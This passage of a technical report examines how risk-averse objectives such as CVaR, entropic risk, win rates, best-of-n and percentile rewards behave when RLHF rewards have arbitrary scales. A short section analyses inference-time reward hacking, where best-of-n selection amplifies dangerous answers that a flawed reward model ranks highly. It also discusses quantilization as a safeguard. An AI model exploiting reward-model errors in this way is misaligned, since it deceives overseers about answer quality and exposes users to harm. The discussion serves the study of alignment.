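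*Position: Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) cites sixty years of behavioral research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed a preference on the spot in response to the context. Neither more attention nor a stated payment would reveal a true difference in value if the person had none in mind.

### What ends up in the tail

A risk-averse objective can therefore give the most weight to the wrong responses. Suppose three models each give a flawless answer, with reward 0, 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the first model makes an obvious spelling mistake, the second gives openly dangerous advice, and the third gives dangerous advice that most annotators miss. Annotators compare each flawed answer only with the flawless one, which they prefer 99%, 99% and 80% of the time, respectively.

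| Model's flaw | Reward of flawed answer | Expected reward | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | −4.6 | −0.46 | −4.6 |
| Openly dangerous advice | −4.6 | −0.46 | −4.6 |
| Subtly dangerous advice | −1.4 | −0.14 | −1.4 |

CVaR ties the misspelling model with the openly dangerous one and ranks the subtly dangerous one first. This ranking stays the same under every change of unit and zero, so it is meaningful in the measurement-theory sense, but it tracks how easily people notice a flaw rather than how much harm the flaw does.

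Expected reward ranks the models the same way, but better answers elsewhere can correct that ranking. If the first model's other answers improved by 0.5, its expected reward would rise to −0.01, overtaking the third model's. Its CVaR would still be −4.6, because CVaR at this α averages only the flawed answers. An objective that puts more weight on the tail depends more on the scale being right there.

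Switching to a quantile doesn't help in this example, because the fitted reward gets the order wrong too, ranking the spelling mistake below the subtly dangerous advice. If annotators who knew about the danger compared those two answers directly, the order would reverse.

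## Can a risk-averse objective count a person's caution twice?

Developers who distrust choice frequencies can instead ask people to choose between gambles. If the choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility, they determine a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, whose expected value ranks gambles as the person does. The resulting reward already reflects any aversion to risk the person has, so applying CVaR or a concave function to it penalizes the same risk a second time.

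### The double-counting argument

Suppose a person is indifferent between a vague medical answer for sure and a gamble that gives a helpful answer with probability 5/6 and a dangerous one otherwise. If we set the helpful answer's reward to 2 and the vague answer's to 1, the dangerous answer's must be −4, because 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × (−4) = 1. These are the rewards from the earlier medical example, but now they come from a choice between gambles.

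A language model that gives the helpful answer 90% of the time and the dangerous one 10% of the time is also a gamble. Its expected reward is 1.4, and the person prefers it to a model that always gives the vague answer, since they would accept a risk of up to one in six. But its CVaR at α = 0.2 is (−4 + 2)/2 = −1, so CVaR ranks the vague model first. The concave function that triples losses gives the risky model 0.6, so it also ranks the vague model first.

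A more cautious person would have answered the original question differently. If they accepted only a 1% risk of the dangerous answer, its reward would be −98, and the risky model's expected reward would be −8. The vague model would then have the higher expected reward without any further adjustment.

The same conflict arises with other numbers. A person with this utility finds a policy as good as a sure outcome whose utility equals the policy's expected reward. CVaR with α below 1 values a sure outcome at its full utility but values any policy with varying rewards below its mean, so it undervalues every risky policy relative to a safe one. An objective E[g(u)] with g concave also ranks some gambles differently than the person does, unless g is a straight line. If it ranked all gambles as the person does, g(u) would be another von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for that person, and such utilities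 differ only in unit and zero.

The argument assumes that the person's choices satisfy the theorem's axioms. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy the independence axiom, which Yaari's theory replaces.

It also assumes that the reward came from choices between gambles. A Bradley–Terry reward comes from choices between definite responses, so it need not reflect how people feel about a model that sometimes responds badly. The reward can still include caution about what happens after a response. For example, an annotator who marks down a treatment that cures most patients but kills a few has already allowed for that risk.

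### Caution about value

People can have two different reasons for avoiding a gamble. Bell and Raiffa, in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988), consider someone who is indifferent between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $0 or $5,000. The gamble's mean is $2,500, so the person gives up $1,000 for certainty. They may value the first $2,500 far more than the second, or they may be nervous about the uncertainty. Bell and Raiffa call the first reason "strength of preference" and the second "intrinsic risk aversion", and ask how much of the $1,000 is due to each.

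Suppose the person considers going from $0 to $2,000 as large an improvement as going from $2,000 to $5,000. Without nervousness, they would be indifferent between the gamble and $2,000. Diminishing value then accounts for $500 of the discount, and intrinsic risk aversion accounts for the other $500.

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, turned this distinction into a theory. They use a value function v, whose differences represent strength of preference, and a utility u, whose expected value ranks gambles. Both are unique up to unit and zero, but they need not be the same. If u(x) = f(v(x)), differentiating twice and dividing gives

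−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ · (−f″/f′).

The left side is Arrow and Pratt's coefficient of risk aversion. The first term on the right measures how quickly extra units lose value, and the second measures caution about value itself. A person is relatively risk averse if the second term is positive, which means f is concave. Someone who is indifferent between three oranges and an even chance of eight or none is risk averse about oranges. But if going from none to three improves things as much for them as going from three to eight, they are relatively risk neutral. A person can also be risk averse about money and risk-seeking about value. This would be true in Bell and Raiffa's example if going from $0 to $1,200 were as large an improvement as going from $1,200 to $5,000.

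If the reward measures strength of preference, a concave function of it doesn't count caution twice. Suppose rewards of 2, 1 and −4 now mean that replacing the dangerous answer with the vague one is five times as great an improvement as replacing the vague answer with the helpful one. A risk-averse person with these values might accept at most a 5% risk of the dangerous answer. To represent this choice, f can leave 2 and 1 unchanged but must lower −4 to −18. The model with a 10% risk then has an expected utility of 0, below the vague model's 1, so the person prefers the vague model. Plain expected reward contradicts that choice here, because it gives the risky model 1.4. The right objective for the same three numbers therefore depends on which question people answered.

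According to Dyer and Sarin, Bell and Raiffa argued that a rational person's relative risk aversion should be constant. A cautious person then has f(v) = −exp(−kv), and their certainty equivalent, in units of value, is entropic risk with θ = k. In the example with a 5% risk, k is about 0.4. So entropic risk can describe a real feature of the person, as long as the developer states k together with the unit of value.

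For decisions that draw on several experts, Dyer and Sarin also suggest that each expert supply only a value function, and that the group or the person responsible supply a single attitude to risk. In RLHF, annotators would say how much better one response is than another, and the developer would decide how cautious to be. This would keep differences in annotators' caution out of the reward.

### What a utility measures

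Economists have long disagreed about whether a utility derived from gambles also measures strength of preference. Wakker (1994) reviews the dispute in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* and quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1951 warning that such utilities are not "some intrinsic amount of good in the outcome". In 1957, Luce and Raiffa listed as a fallacy the idea that these utilities represent strength of preference. In 1958, William Baumol wrote that the von Neumann–Morgenstern index is "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense (quoted on Econlib).

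Although the index is unique up to unit and zero, u(A) − u(B) = u(B) − u(C) means only that the person is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. It doesn't follow that A is better than B by as much as B is better than C. John Harsanyi thought it should follow, because he held that choices between gambles should depend only on how strongly a person prefers the outcomes. Dyer and Sarin report that Daniel Ellsberg, among others, rejected this because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk.

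In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Rakesh Sarin gives conditions under which the two measures coincide. The key condition is that, in a gamble on an event such as a coin toss, how much better one prize for heads is than another must not depend on the prize for tails. Someone who would be especially disappointed to miss a large prize might violate it. Dyer and Sarin point out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not imply this condition.

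The same issue arose over Harsanyi's defense of utilitarianism. He proved that the overall good is a sum of individual von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities if each individual's good and the overall good satisfy expected utility theory and whatever is better for everyone is better overall. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilitarians want to add up well-being, and that the theorem doesn't show that these utilities measure it. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion requires a cardinal utility.

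Suppose two people could both have a utility of 0.5, or one could have 1 and the other 0. The utilities add up to 1 in both cases. If well-being is the square root of utility, the total is 1.41 in the equal case and 1 in the unequal one. Taking the square root doesn't change how either person ranks outcomes, so we can't tell from those rankings which sum is right.

Harsanyi replied that it was mere "camouflage" to use the utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them a measure of welfare. Hilary Greaves defends him on different grounds in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. On her account, the disagreement is about what "well-being" means.

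The double-counting argument does not depend on who is right. If well-being w is the square root of u, then E[u] and E[w²] are the same quantity, so a person who maximizes one also maximizes the other, and the ranking of policies is the same under either description. The argument does assume that a developer should follow the person's own choices between gambles. Sen's objection matters when a developer adds up different people's rewards, or wants to rank policies by how much good they do even where this conflicts with people's choices.

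### Caution about probabilities

Many people's choices do not fit expected utility. In Maurice Allais's example, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If $0 has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, the first choice implies that the utility of $5 million is above 1.1, and the second implies that it is below 1.1. A person who makes both choices has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, so the double-counting argument doesn't apply to them as it stands.

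John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility and Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allow for such choices by separating attitude to risk from utility. If the possible outcomes have utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the value of a gamble is

u₁ + Σ h(P(outcome i or better)) · (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 2 to n.

The function h plays the same role as in Yaari's theory, but here utility need not be linear in the outcomes. If h(p) = p² and $5 million has a utility of 2, the 10% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million has a value of 0.012. The three-way gamble has a value of 0.990, less than the sure million's value of 1. The theory therefore fits both of the common choices.

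The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who prefer one cup of coffee to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys each cup equally but doesn't want to risk having none. Expected utility theory has to give both of them a concave utility function. In Buchak's theory, the first person can have h(p) = p and no extra utility from a second cup, while the second has utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and h(p) = p². Both value the gamble at 0.5 and the sure cup at 1.

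CVaR has this form too, with h(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α). For the model with a 10% risk of a dangerous answer and α = 0.2, h(0.9) = 0.5, which gives −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1, as before. So if a person weights probabilities with this h, the CVaR of their utilities is the right objective. Any other quantile-weighted average of utilities is right for a person with the corresponding h.

This defense works only if the developer allowed for h when measuring the utilities. Suppose the dangerous, vague and helpful answers have utilities of 0, 0.833 and 1, and the person has h(p) = p². The developer asks what chance of getting the helpful answer, with the dangerous one otherwise, would be as good as getting the vague answer for sure. The person says 91.3%, because 0.913² is about 0.833. A developer who assumes expected utility would record the vague answer's utility as 0.913. Now suppose a model gives the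 helpful answer 93% of the time and the dangerous one 7% of the time.

| How the developer measured utility | Objective | Vague answer | Risky model | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing for h | weighted by h | 0.833 | 0.865 | risky model |
| Assuming expected utility | expected value | 0.913 | 0.930 | risky model |
| Assuming expected utility | weighted by h | 0.913 | 0.865 | vague answer |

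The person would accept the risky model, so only the last row contradicts their choice. In that row, the developer counts the weighting twice, once in the utility and again in the objective. The second row gives the right answer in this example, but no utility can make expected value fit all of the person's choices.

Experiments suggest that this kind of error is common. In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) measured people's utility of money in four ways, one of which used judgments of strength of preference instead of gambles. Under expected utility, three of the methods agreed, but the fourth, which used a two-thirds chance of the larger prize, gave a different result. People typically treat a two-thirds chance as smaller than it is, and assuming expected utility means attributing the resulting caution to concave utility.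 After a correction for this probability weighting, all four agreed.

This also complicates the case for treating value and utility as separate. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a field study of 253 farmers facing price risk, found the two to be distinct. But Abdellaoui and colleagues cite earlier work in which different ways of measuring utility from gambles gave results that differed from each other as much as from strength of preference. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from assuming expected utility. If so, a reward based on strength of preference could serve directly as the utility, and h would account for all the remaining caution. However, Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiment used only gains of money, so it doesn't show that the same holds for harmful answers.

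A person can have both kinds of caution, and a developer can count each once. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility* (Eeckhoudt and Laeven, 2015) shows that, for small risks, the amount a person would pay to avoid a gamble is approximately the sum of two parts. One part comes from the curvature of the utility and grows with the square of the stakes. The other comes from the probability weighting function h and grows in proportion to the stakes. Because the parts grow at different rates, varying the stakes helps to tell them apart.

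Wakker favors rank-dependent theories because they allow one utility for risky and riskless decisions, but he thinks their main weakness is that an outcome's weight can jump when it overtakes another in the ranking. Because these theories give up the independence axiom, people who follow them may also abandon their own earlier plans or turn down free information. A developer may see this as a reason to correct people's choices instead of reproducing them.

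### Caution about errors in the reward

A developer can also reply that CVaR is meant to limit the damage if the reward model is wrong, and has nothing to do with the person's taste for risk. Used this way, CVaR doesn't count the person's caution twice. When people choose between gambles, they respond to stated chances of known outcomes, so their answers contain no allowance for a developer's later mistakes in estimating their utilities.

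Ellsberg's best-known example shows that caution about unknown chances differs from caution about known ones. An urn contains red, black and yellow balls. A third are red, but nobody knows how the rest divide between black and yellow. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that fewer than a third of the balls are black, and the second that fewer than a third are yellow. Both can't be true, because black and yellow balls together make up two thirds of the urn. Every bet offers the same prize, so no utility function could explain these choices.

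If error is the reason for caution, the amount of caution should depend on the size of the errors. A developer would then raise α toward 1 as the reward model improved, but would have no reason to do so if α reflected a person's taste for risk. CVaR also protects against only some errors. Suppose a policy earns 1 on 95% of its responses and, because of a flaw in the reward model, 50 on the rest. Its expected reward is 3.45, which beats a policy that always earns 2. At α = 0.5 its CVaR is 1, so the flaw no longer raises its score. But if the reward model mistakenly gives a dangerous answer a reward of 1 instead of −4, CVaR treats that answer like any other with a reward of 1.

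A more direct hedge would consider several candidate rewards. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether a person would accept a one-in-six risk of the dangerous answer or only one in a hundred. With rewards of 2 for the helpful answer and 1 for the vague one, the dangerous answer has a reward of −4 under candidate 1 (one in six) and −98 under candidate 2 (one in a hundred). The developer could rank policies by their average expected reward across the candidates or by their lowest. The table compares the vague answer with a model that gives the helpful answer 95% of the time and the dangerous one 5% of the time.

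| Scale | Policy | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful = 2, vague = 1 | Vague answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Risky model | 1.7 | −3 | −0.65 | −3 |
| Helpful = 1, dangerous = 0 | Vague answer | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| | Risky model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both methods favor the vague answer on the first scale and the risky model on the second. Changing the offsets alone can reverse a ranking by the lowest score, as it can with several reward models. Here the ranking by the average reverses too, because choices between gambles don't fix either the unit or the zero of each candidate. The developer's motive for caution therefore doesn't affect the problem of scale, either here or when CVaR is applied to a single reward learned from rankings.

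Some methods for handling several candidates do not need a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the candidates to members of a committee and describes a rule that excludes an option only if every member prefers the same alternative. On both scales, candidate 1 ranks the risky model higher and candidate 2 ranks the vague answer higher, so this rule permits either policy.

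## What can be done with comparisons alone?

Payments and gambles require asking people new questions. A developer who has only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can instead choose an objective that depends only on how responses are ranked. Quantiles are the standard example, but they ignore how bad the worst outcomes are. The developer has other options if they compare policies with each other or with a baseline, or accept that some pairs of policies remain unranked.

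### Winning against a baseline

The win rate of a policy π against a baseline policy ρ on prompt x is

W(π, ρ | x) = P(r(x,y) > r(x,z)) + ½ · P(r(x,y) = r(x,z)),

where y is a response from π and z an independent response from ρ. A strictly increasing transformation of the rewards for x preserves their order, so it leaves W unchanged. Each prompt can have its own transformation, so the average win rate over prompts stays the same too. This does not contradict the theorem that only quantiles survive. That theorem covers measures computed from one policy's rewards alone, whereas here the baseline's rewards change along with the policy's.

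The medical model from the start of this report gives a helpful answer 70% of the time, a vague one 20% and a dangerous one 10%. Its win rate against a model that always gives the vague answer is 0.7 + 0.2/2 = 80%, counting a tie as half a win. The win rate would be the same if the dangerous answer were only slightly worse than the vague one, because it doesn't depend on how bad each loss is.

When people's choices are noisy, a developer can compare two policies by averaging the probability that people prefer one policy's response y to the other's response z, instead of counting how often y has the higher reward. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that this method needs only estimates of those probabilities, not the Bradley–Terry model.

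*Preference learning made easy* (2025) treats win rate as one of a family of objectives that apply a function h to the preference probability before averaging. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is the win rate. If h is the log odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective is the difference in expected reward, as in ordinary RLHF. The paper proves that under the Bradley–Terry model, always giving the top-ranked response is optimal for every objective in the family and every baseline. If a KL penalty rules out that policy, the optimal policy depends on h.

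Pairwise wins do not always produce a ranking. Suppose three policies each give three equally likely responses to a prompt. The rewards are 2, 4 and 9 for A's responses, 1, 6 and 8 for B's, and 3, 5 and 7 for C's. A wins five of its nine equally likely pairings with B, because its 2 and its 4 each beat B's 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's rewards. The table gives the win rate of each row's policy.

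| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| B | 4/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| C | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

Policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A single reward orders all nine responses, so the cycle does not come from inconsistent annotators. Each of the three comparisons is meaningful, but together they do not identify a best policy.

Comparing every policy with one fixed baseline gives each a single number and removes the cycle, but the ranking then depends on the baseline. With B as the baseline the order is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A. If these were the only options, Nash learning would pick A, B or C with equal probability. That mixture wins half the time against each of them, so none beats it.

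### Best of n and worst of n

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking affects which one that is. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives the exact probability of returning response y as

F(x,y)ⁿ − F⁻(x,y)ⁿ,

where F is the probability that a single draw ranks no higher than y, and F⁻ is the probability that it ranks strictly lower. For the dangerous answer in the medical example, F is 0.1 and F⁻ is 0. Best-of-4 therefore returns it with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 times, compared with once in ten for a single draw.

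This works only if the reward model ranks the dangerous answer last. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are dangerous in a way that annotators miss, and the reward model ranks them first. Best-of-4 then returns a dangerous answer 4% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions on the sampling method, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It can therefore rise up to some n and then fall, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

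Replacing best-of-n with worst-of-n gives a risk-averse objective. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who asks a chatbot the same question n times and keeps the worst answer. They compare two policies by their win rate, which is how often the worst of n responses from one beats the worst of n from the other. This again depends only on the ranking of responses.

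In the medical example, the worst of four answers (N = 4) is helpful with probability 0.7⁴ = 24%, dangerous with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%, and vague otherwise. Its win rate against a model that always gives the vague answer is 45%, so the vague model is preferred. With N = 3, the win rate rises to 54% and the preference reverses. A developer can therefore use N to set a degree of caution without measuring the gaps between rewards. But N reflects how often the dangerous answer appears, and the developer still doesn't know how much harm that answer does.

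### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer to limit the damage when the ranking is wrong. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how a quantilizer sorts the possible actions by expected utility and then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution γ. For example, γ might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

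A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action in the top fraction by 1/q and never takes the others. So for any cost c that is never negative,

E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · E[c] under γ.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most ten times that of the base distribution. The bound holds even for harms that the utility leaves out. It also has an absolute meaning that a learned reward lacks, because it applies to the true cost, whatever its unit. In the example where 1% of answers are dangerous in a way that annotators miss, the quantilizer gives a dangerous answer at most 10% of the time.

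Taylor shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. Best-of-n also raises the probability of a response by at most a factor of n. If many different responses are possible, best-of-10 returns one that ranks, on average, above 91% of the base distribution. Under the same limit, quantilization picks at random from the top tenth, and its responses rank above 95% on average.

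If each action is a single response that the developer scores directly, a ranking is enough to sort the actions. If an action can lead to several outcomes, sorting by expected utility also requires the size of the utility gaps between them. Quantilization also depends heavily on the base distribution γ. If ordinary actions in γ are often very bad, a limit of ten times their expected harm still allows a lot of harm. Taylor also found that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

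In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, an author who favors AI systems with diminishing marginal utility calls training a quantilizer an open problem. For single responses, a developer can approximate a quantilizer without training by generating 1,000 responses and returning one of the best 100 at random, though the other 999 go unused.

### Percentiles as rewards

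Several recent methods build the ranking into the reward itself. Balashankar and colleagues replace the reward of a response by its percentile among the reference model's responses to the same prompt:

C(x,y) = P(r(x,z) < r(x,y)) + ½ · P(r(x,z) = r(x,y)), with z drawn from π_ref.

Any strictly increasing transformation of r provably leaves C unchanged. A policy's average percentile is its win rate against the reference model. If ties are negligible, the reference model's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt.

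The estimate of C for a response is the fraction of 100 reference-model responses to the same prompt that score lower. By the error bound, there is a 95% probability that all the estimated percentiles for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones. That is accurate enough to tell a median response from a poor one, but it does not guarantee that a developer can tell a response at the 1st percentile from one at the 10th.

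A developer can then apply a further function to the percentile. Balashankar and colleagues use −exp(−10C), where C is the percentile as a fraction, to protect against the worst of N answers. Moving an answer from the bottom to the 10th percentile raises this reward by 0.63, and moving one from the 90th percentile to the top raises it by less than 0.0001. They trained PaLM-2 S, a Google model, to be harmless, and a larger model's scores served as the true reward. The worst-of-N win rate against the starting model was up to 5% higher than with the best earlier method.

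*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses percentiles for a different reason. DPO needs pairs of responses to cancel the factor Z(x), which is normally too hard to compute. With percentile rewards, Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, so the developer can train on one response at a time. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, programs written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed an average of 32.7% of tests after this training, compared with 30.2% after DPO and 20.9% before either.

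Two papers compute percentiles from other pools. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) ranks 25 responses to the same prompt against each other during training, because a reward of 5.0 could be excellent for a hard prompt but mediocre for an easy one. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) rewards each correct program by its percentile in a pool of reference solutions.

Percentiles have a fixed unit and zero, so even the measures that failed the earlier tests, such as entropic risk and mean minus variance, give definite rankings when a developer applies them to percentiles. The KL coefficient β also becomes a pure number.

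Using percentiles, like GRPO's normalization, treats all prompts as equally important. Suppose half the prompts are medical questions and half are requests for poems. The reference model gives a dangerous medical answer 10% of the time and a clumsy poem 10% of the time. These are the lowest-ranked responses to each kind of prompt, so both have a percentile of 0.05. A policy that halves the rate of dangerous answers and leaves the poems unchanged then has the same pooled distribution of percentiles as one that halves the rate of clumsy poems and leaves the medical answers unchanged. Any risk measure that depends only on this distribution gives the two policies the same score.

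The same thing happens in training. At β = 0.1, the best policy for percentile rewards beats the reference model 90% of the time on every prompt. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.3 on every prompt, including those where more is at stake.

Percentiles also depend on the reference model. If that model gave the dangerous answer 80% of the time and the vague one the other 20%, the vague answer would have a percentile of 0.9. If it never gave a rude or dangerous answer, and both ranked below every answer it did give, both would have a percentile of 0.

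A prompt's average reward cannot be used to compare it with other prompts, because the average shifts with the prompt's offset. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards with a common fixed range, such as the share of tests passed, avoid this problem.

*Poolwise* (2026) tested corrections to raw rewards for selecting the best responses from a pool covering many prompts. The corrections based on a reference policy, including subtracting its average reward, did not clearly improve on raw rewards on new data. The raw offsets were therefore about as useful for comparing quality across prompts as the reference policy's average reward.

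### Risk measures on preference probabilities

Preference probabilities also run from 0 to 1. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, build a risk-averse objective on them, which they call a risk-sensitive preference game. In ordinary Nash learning, the value of a response y is its average probability of beating a response y″ from an opponent. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure ρ:

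v(x,y) = ρ[P(y preferred to y″, given x)], with y″ drawn from the opponent.

The model plays against a copy of itself. At equilibrium,

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(v(x,y)/β),

with π* also as the opponent. For ρ they use CVaR or entropic risk, whose parameter they write as τ. Since probabilities have a fixed unit, τ = 10 means the same degree of caution whatever reward model someone might fit to the choices.

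The tail in this objective is over the opponent's responses to the same prompt. Suppose response S beats each of them 60% of the time, while response T beats half of them 95% of the time and the other half 35%. T has the higher average win rate, 65%, but at α = 0.5 its CVaR is 35%, compared with 60% for S.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward is more likely to win against every opponent, so CVaR and entropic risk always rank the responses to a prompt by reward. No Bradley–Terry reward could therefore produce this example. Risk aversion changes the gaps between the responses' values, but it can change their order only if people's preferences do not fit a single reward.

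The objective is risk-averse about which opponent a response will face, but risk-neutral about which response the model will produce, because it takes an ordinary average of v over the model's responses. A policy that gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time therefore gets no extra penalty for its bad tail.

Horwitz and colleagues also allow a tail over groups of annotators. The fixed scale is an advantage here, because the worst-off group is well defined for preference probabilities but not for learned rewards. A group counts as worst off if it would choose the alternative most often, however strongly its members feel about it.

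They tested the opponent version on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two responses people prefer and grades the harm in each on three levels of severity. They trained Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, with eight sampled opponent responses, so CVaR at α = 0.25 averages over the two that a response is least likely to beat. They then compared the trained models with eight other models on new prompts, counting a win for a model only if a judge model preferred its response and a separate harm model scored it as safer.

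The table gives the average win rate, in percent, on the worst 12.5% of prompts. This tail is over prompts, so it differs from the tail used in training.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Most severe harms | Mildest harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, one opponent sample | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic risk, τ = 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
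| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

The entropic model did best in every column, while the CVaR models did slightly worse than the risk-neutral one on both kinds of harmful prompt. On random prompts, the reported uncertainty is 12.3 points for the risk-neutral model and 9.5 for the entropic one, about as large as the gap between them. The risk-neutral model was also trained with one opponent sample instead of eight. Horwitz and colleagues also report that risk-neutral models trained with eight samples were largely indistinguishable from the risk-averse ones on random prompts, but differed from them on the prompts with the most severe harms. Much of the ten-point gain in the first column may therefore come from the extra samples.

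### Verdicts that hold on every scale

A developer can also refuse to rank two policies unless every admissible reward gives the same ranking. For an ordinal scale, the right test is the first-order stochastic dominance mentioned earlier. Policy X dominates policy Y if X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any given reward level. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the classical result that X dominates Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility under every nondecreasing utility function.

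Suppose the old version of the medical model gives the dangerous answer 10% of the time, the vague one 20% and the helpful one 70%, while a new version gives them 5%, 25% and 70% of the time. The new version is less likely to give the dangerous answer and just as likely to give either the dangerous or the vague one (30%), so it dominates the old version. Its expected reward, and its quantiles and CVaR at every level, are therefore at least as high for any rewards that keep the three answers in the same order.

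If the new version had instead given the vague answer 40% of the time and the helpful one 55%, neither version would dominate. The new one would be dangerous less often but also helpful less often, and a ranking of the answers does not show how much helpfulness to give up for greater safety.

Dominance also solves the problem of prompt offsets. If X dominates Y on every prompt, it still does after any increasing transformation of each prompt's rewards, so it also dominates Y in the pooled distribution. No choice of offsets can then reverse their ranking by pooled CVaR. But this requires one policy to be at least as good as the other on every prompt, which a newly trained model rarely is.

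Dominance leaves many other pairs unranked. *Improved Mixing of Critical Hardcore Model* (2025), a paper on random sampling, notes that when two different distributions have the same mean, neither dominates the other. Policies A, B and C in the cycle all have a mean of 5, so none dominates another. Dominance can't produce cycles, because if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z.

*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) trains language models toward stochastic dominance, pushing the distribution of rewards for preferred responses above that for rejected ones. It pools responses across prompts and uses DPO's implicit reward, so whether one distribution dominates the other depends on the zero point of DPO's reward for each prompt.

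Second-order dominance ranks more pairs than first-order dominance but assumes more. X dominates Y if every nondecreasing concave utility function gives X at least as high an expected value or, equivalently, if X has at least as high a CVaR at every α. The ranking still holds after any increasing concave transformation of the reward, because the composition of two increasing concave functions is also increasing and concave. Second-order dominance suits a developer who trusts the order of the fitted rewards and believes that their scale, if anything, understates how much worse the bad responses are.

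Suppose policy P earns 1 or 2 with equal probability, and policy Q earns 0 or 3 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 1.5, so neither dominates in the first-order sense. For α up to 0.5, P's CVaR is 1 and Q's is 0. P's CVaR stays higher until both reach 1.5 at α = 1, so P dominates Q in the second-order sense. Taking square roots of the rewards, a concave transformation, gives P a mean of 1.21 and Q a mean of 0.87. Squaring the rewards, a convex transformation, gives P a mean of 2.5 and Q a mean of 4.5, so P no longer dominates.

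We saw earlier that a risk measure must be a quantile if its ranking is to stay the same under every increasing concave transformation. Second-order dominance avoids that restriction because it can leave some pairs unranked. If Q's better outcome improves from 3 to 3.1, its mean rises to 1.55 and P no longer dominates, although Q's worse outcome is still 0.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses both kinds of dominance to compare finished models, where "neither is better" can be an acceptable answer. But training requires a choice between any two policies the model can represent. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) points out that this makes it difficult even to define an optimal model by dominance, and instead proposes a numerical objective derived from dominance.

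## Which further questions to people would fix the scale?

To get an objective that reflects how bad the worst responses are, a developer has to ask people something new. The right question depends on what information is missing.

| Unknown | Question | What the answers determine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt offsets C(x) | Is this answer to one prompt better than that answer to another? | the level of one prompt's rewards relative to the other's |
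| Prompt offsets C(x) | Is this response acceptable? | each prompt's level relative to a common standard |
| Spacing of outcomes | Which of these two improvements is larger? | strength of preference, up to unit and zero |
| Spacing of outcomes | How much better is this response, on a slider? | the ratio of two gaps, unless the slider reaches its end |
| Spacing and attitude to risk together | What chance of harm would you accept to get more help? | von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, if the person maximizes expected utility |
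| Utility apart from probability weighting | How much worse could one outcome get if another improved by a fixed amount? | utility, even if the person distorts probabilities |

### Comparing different prompts

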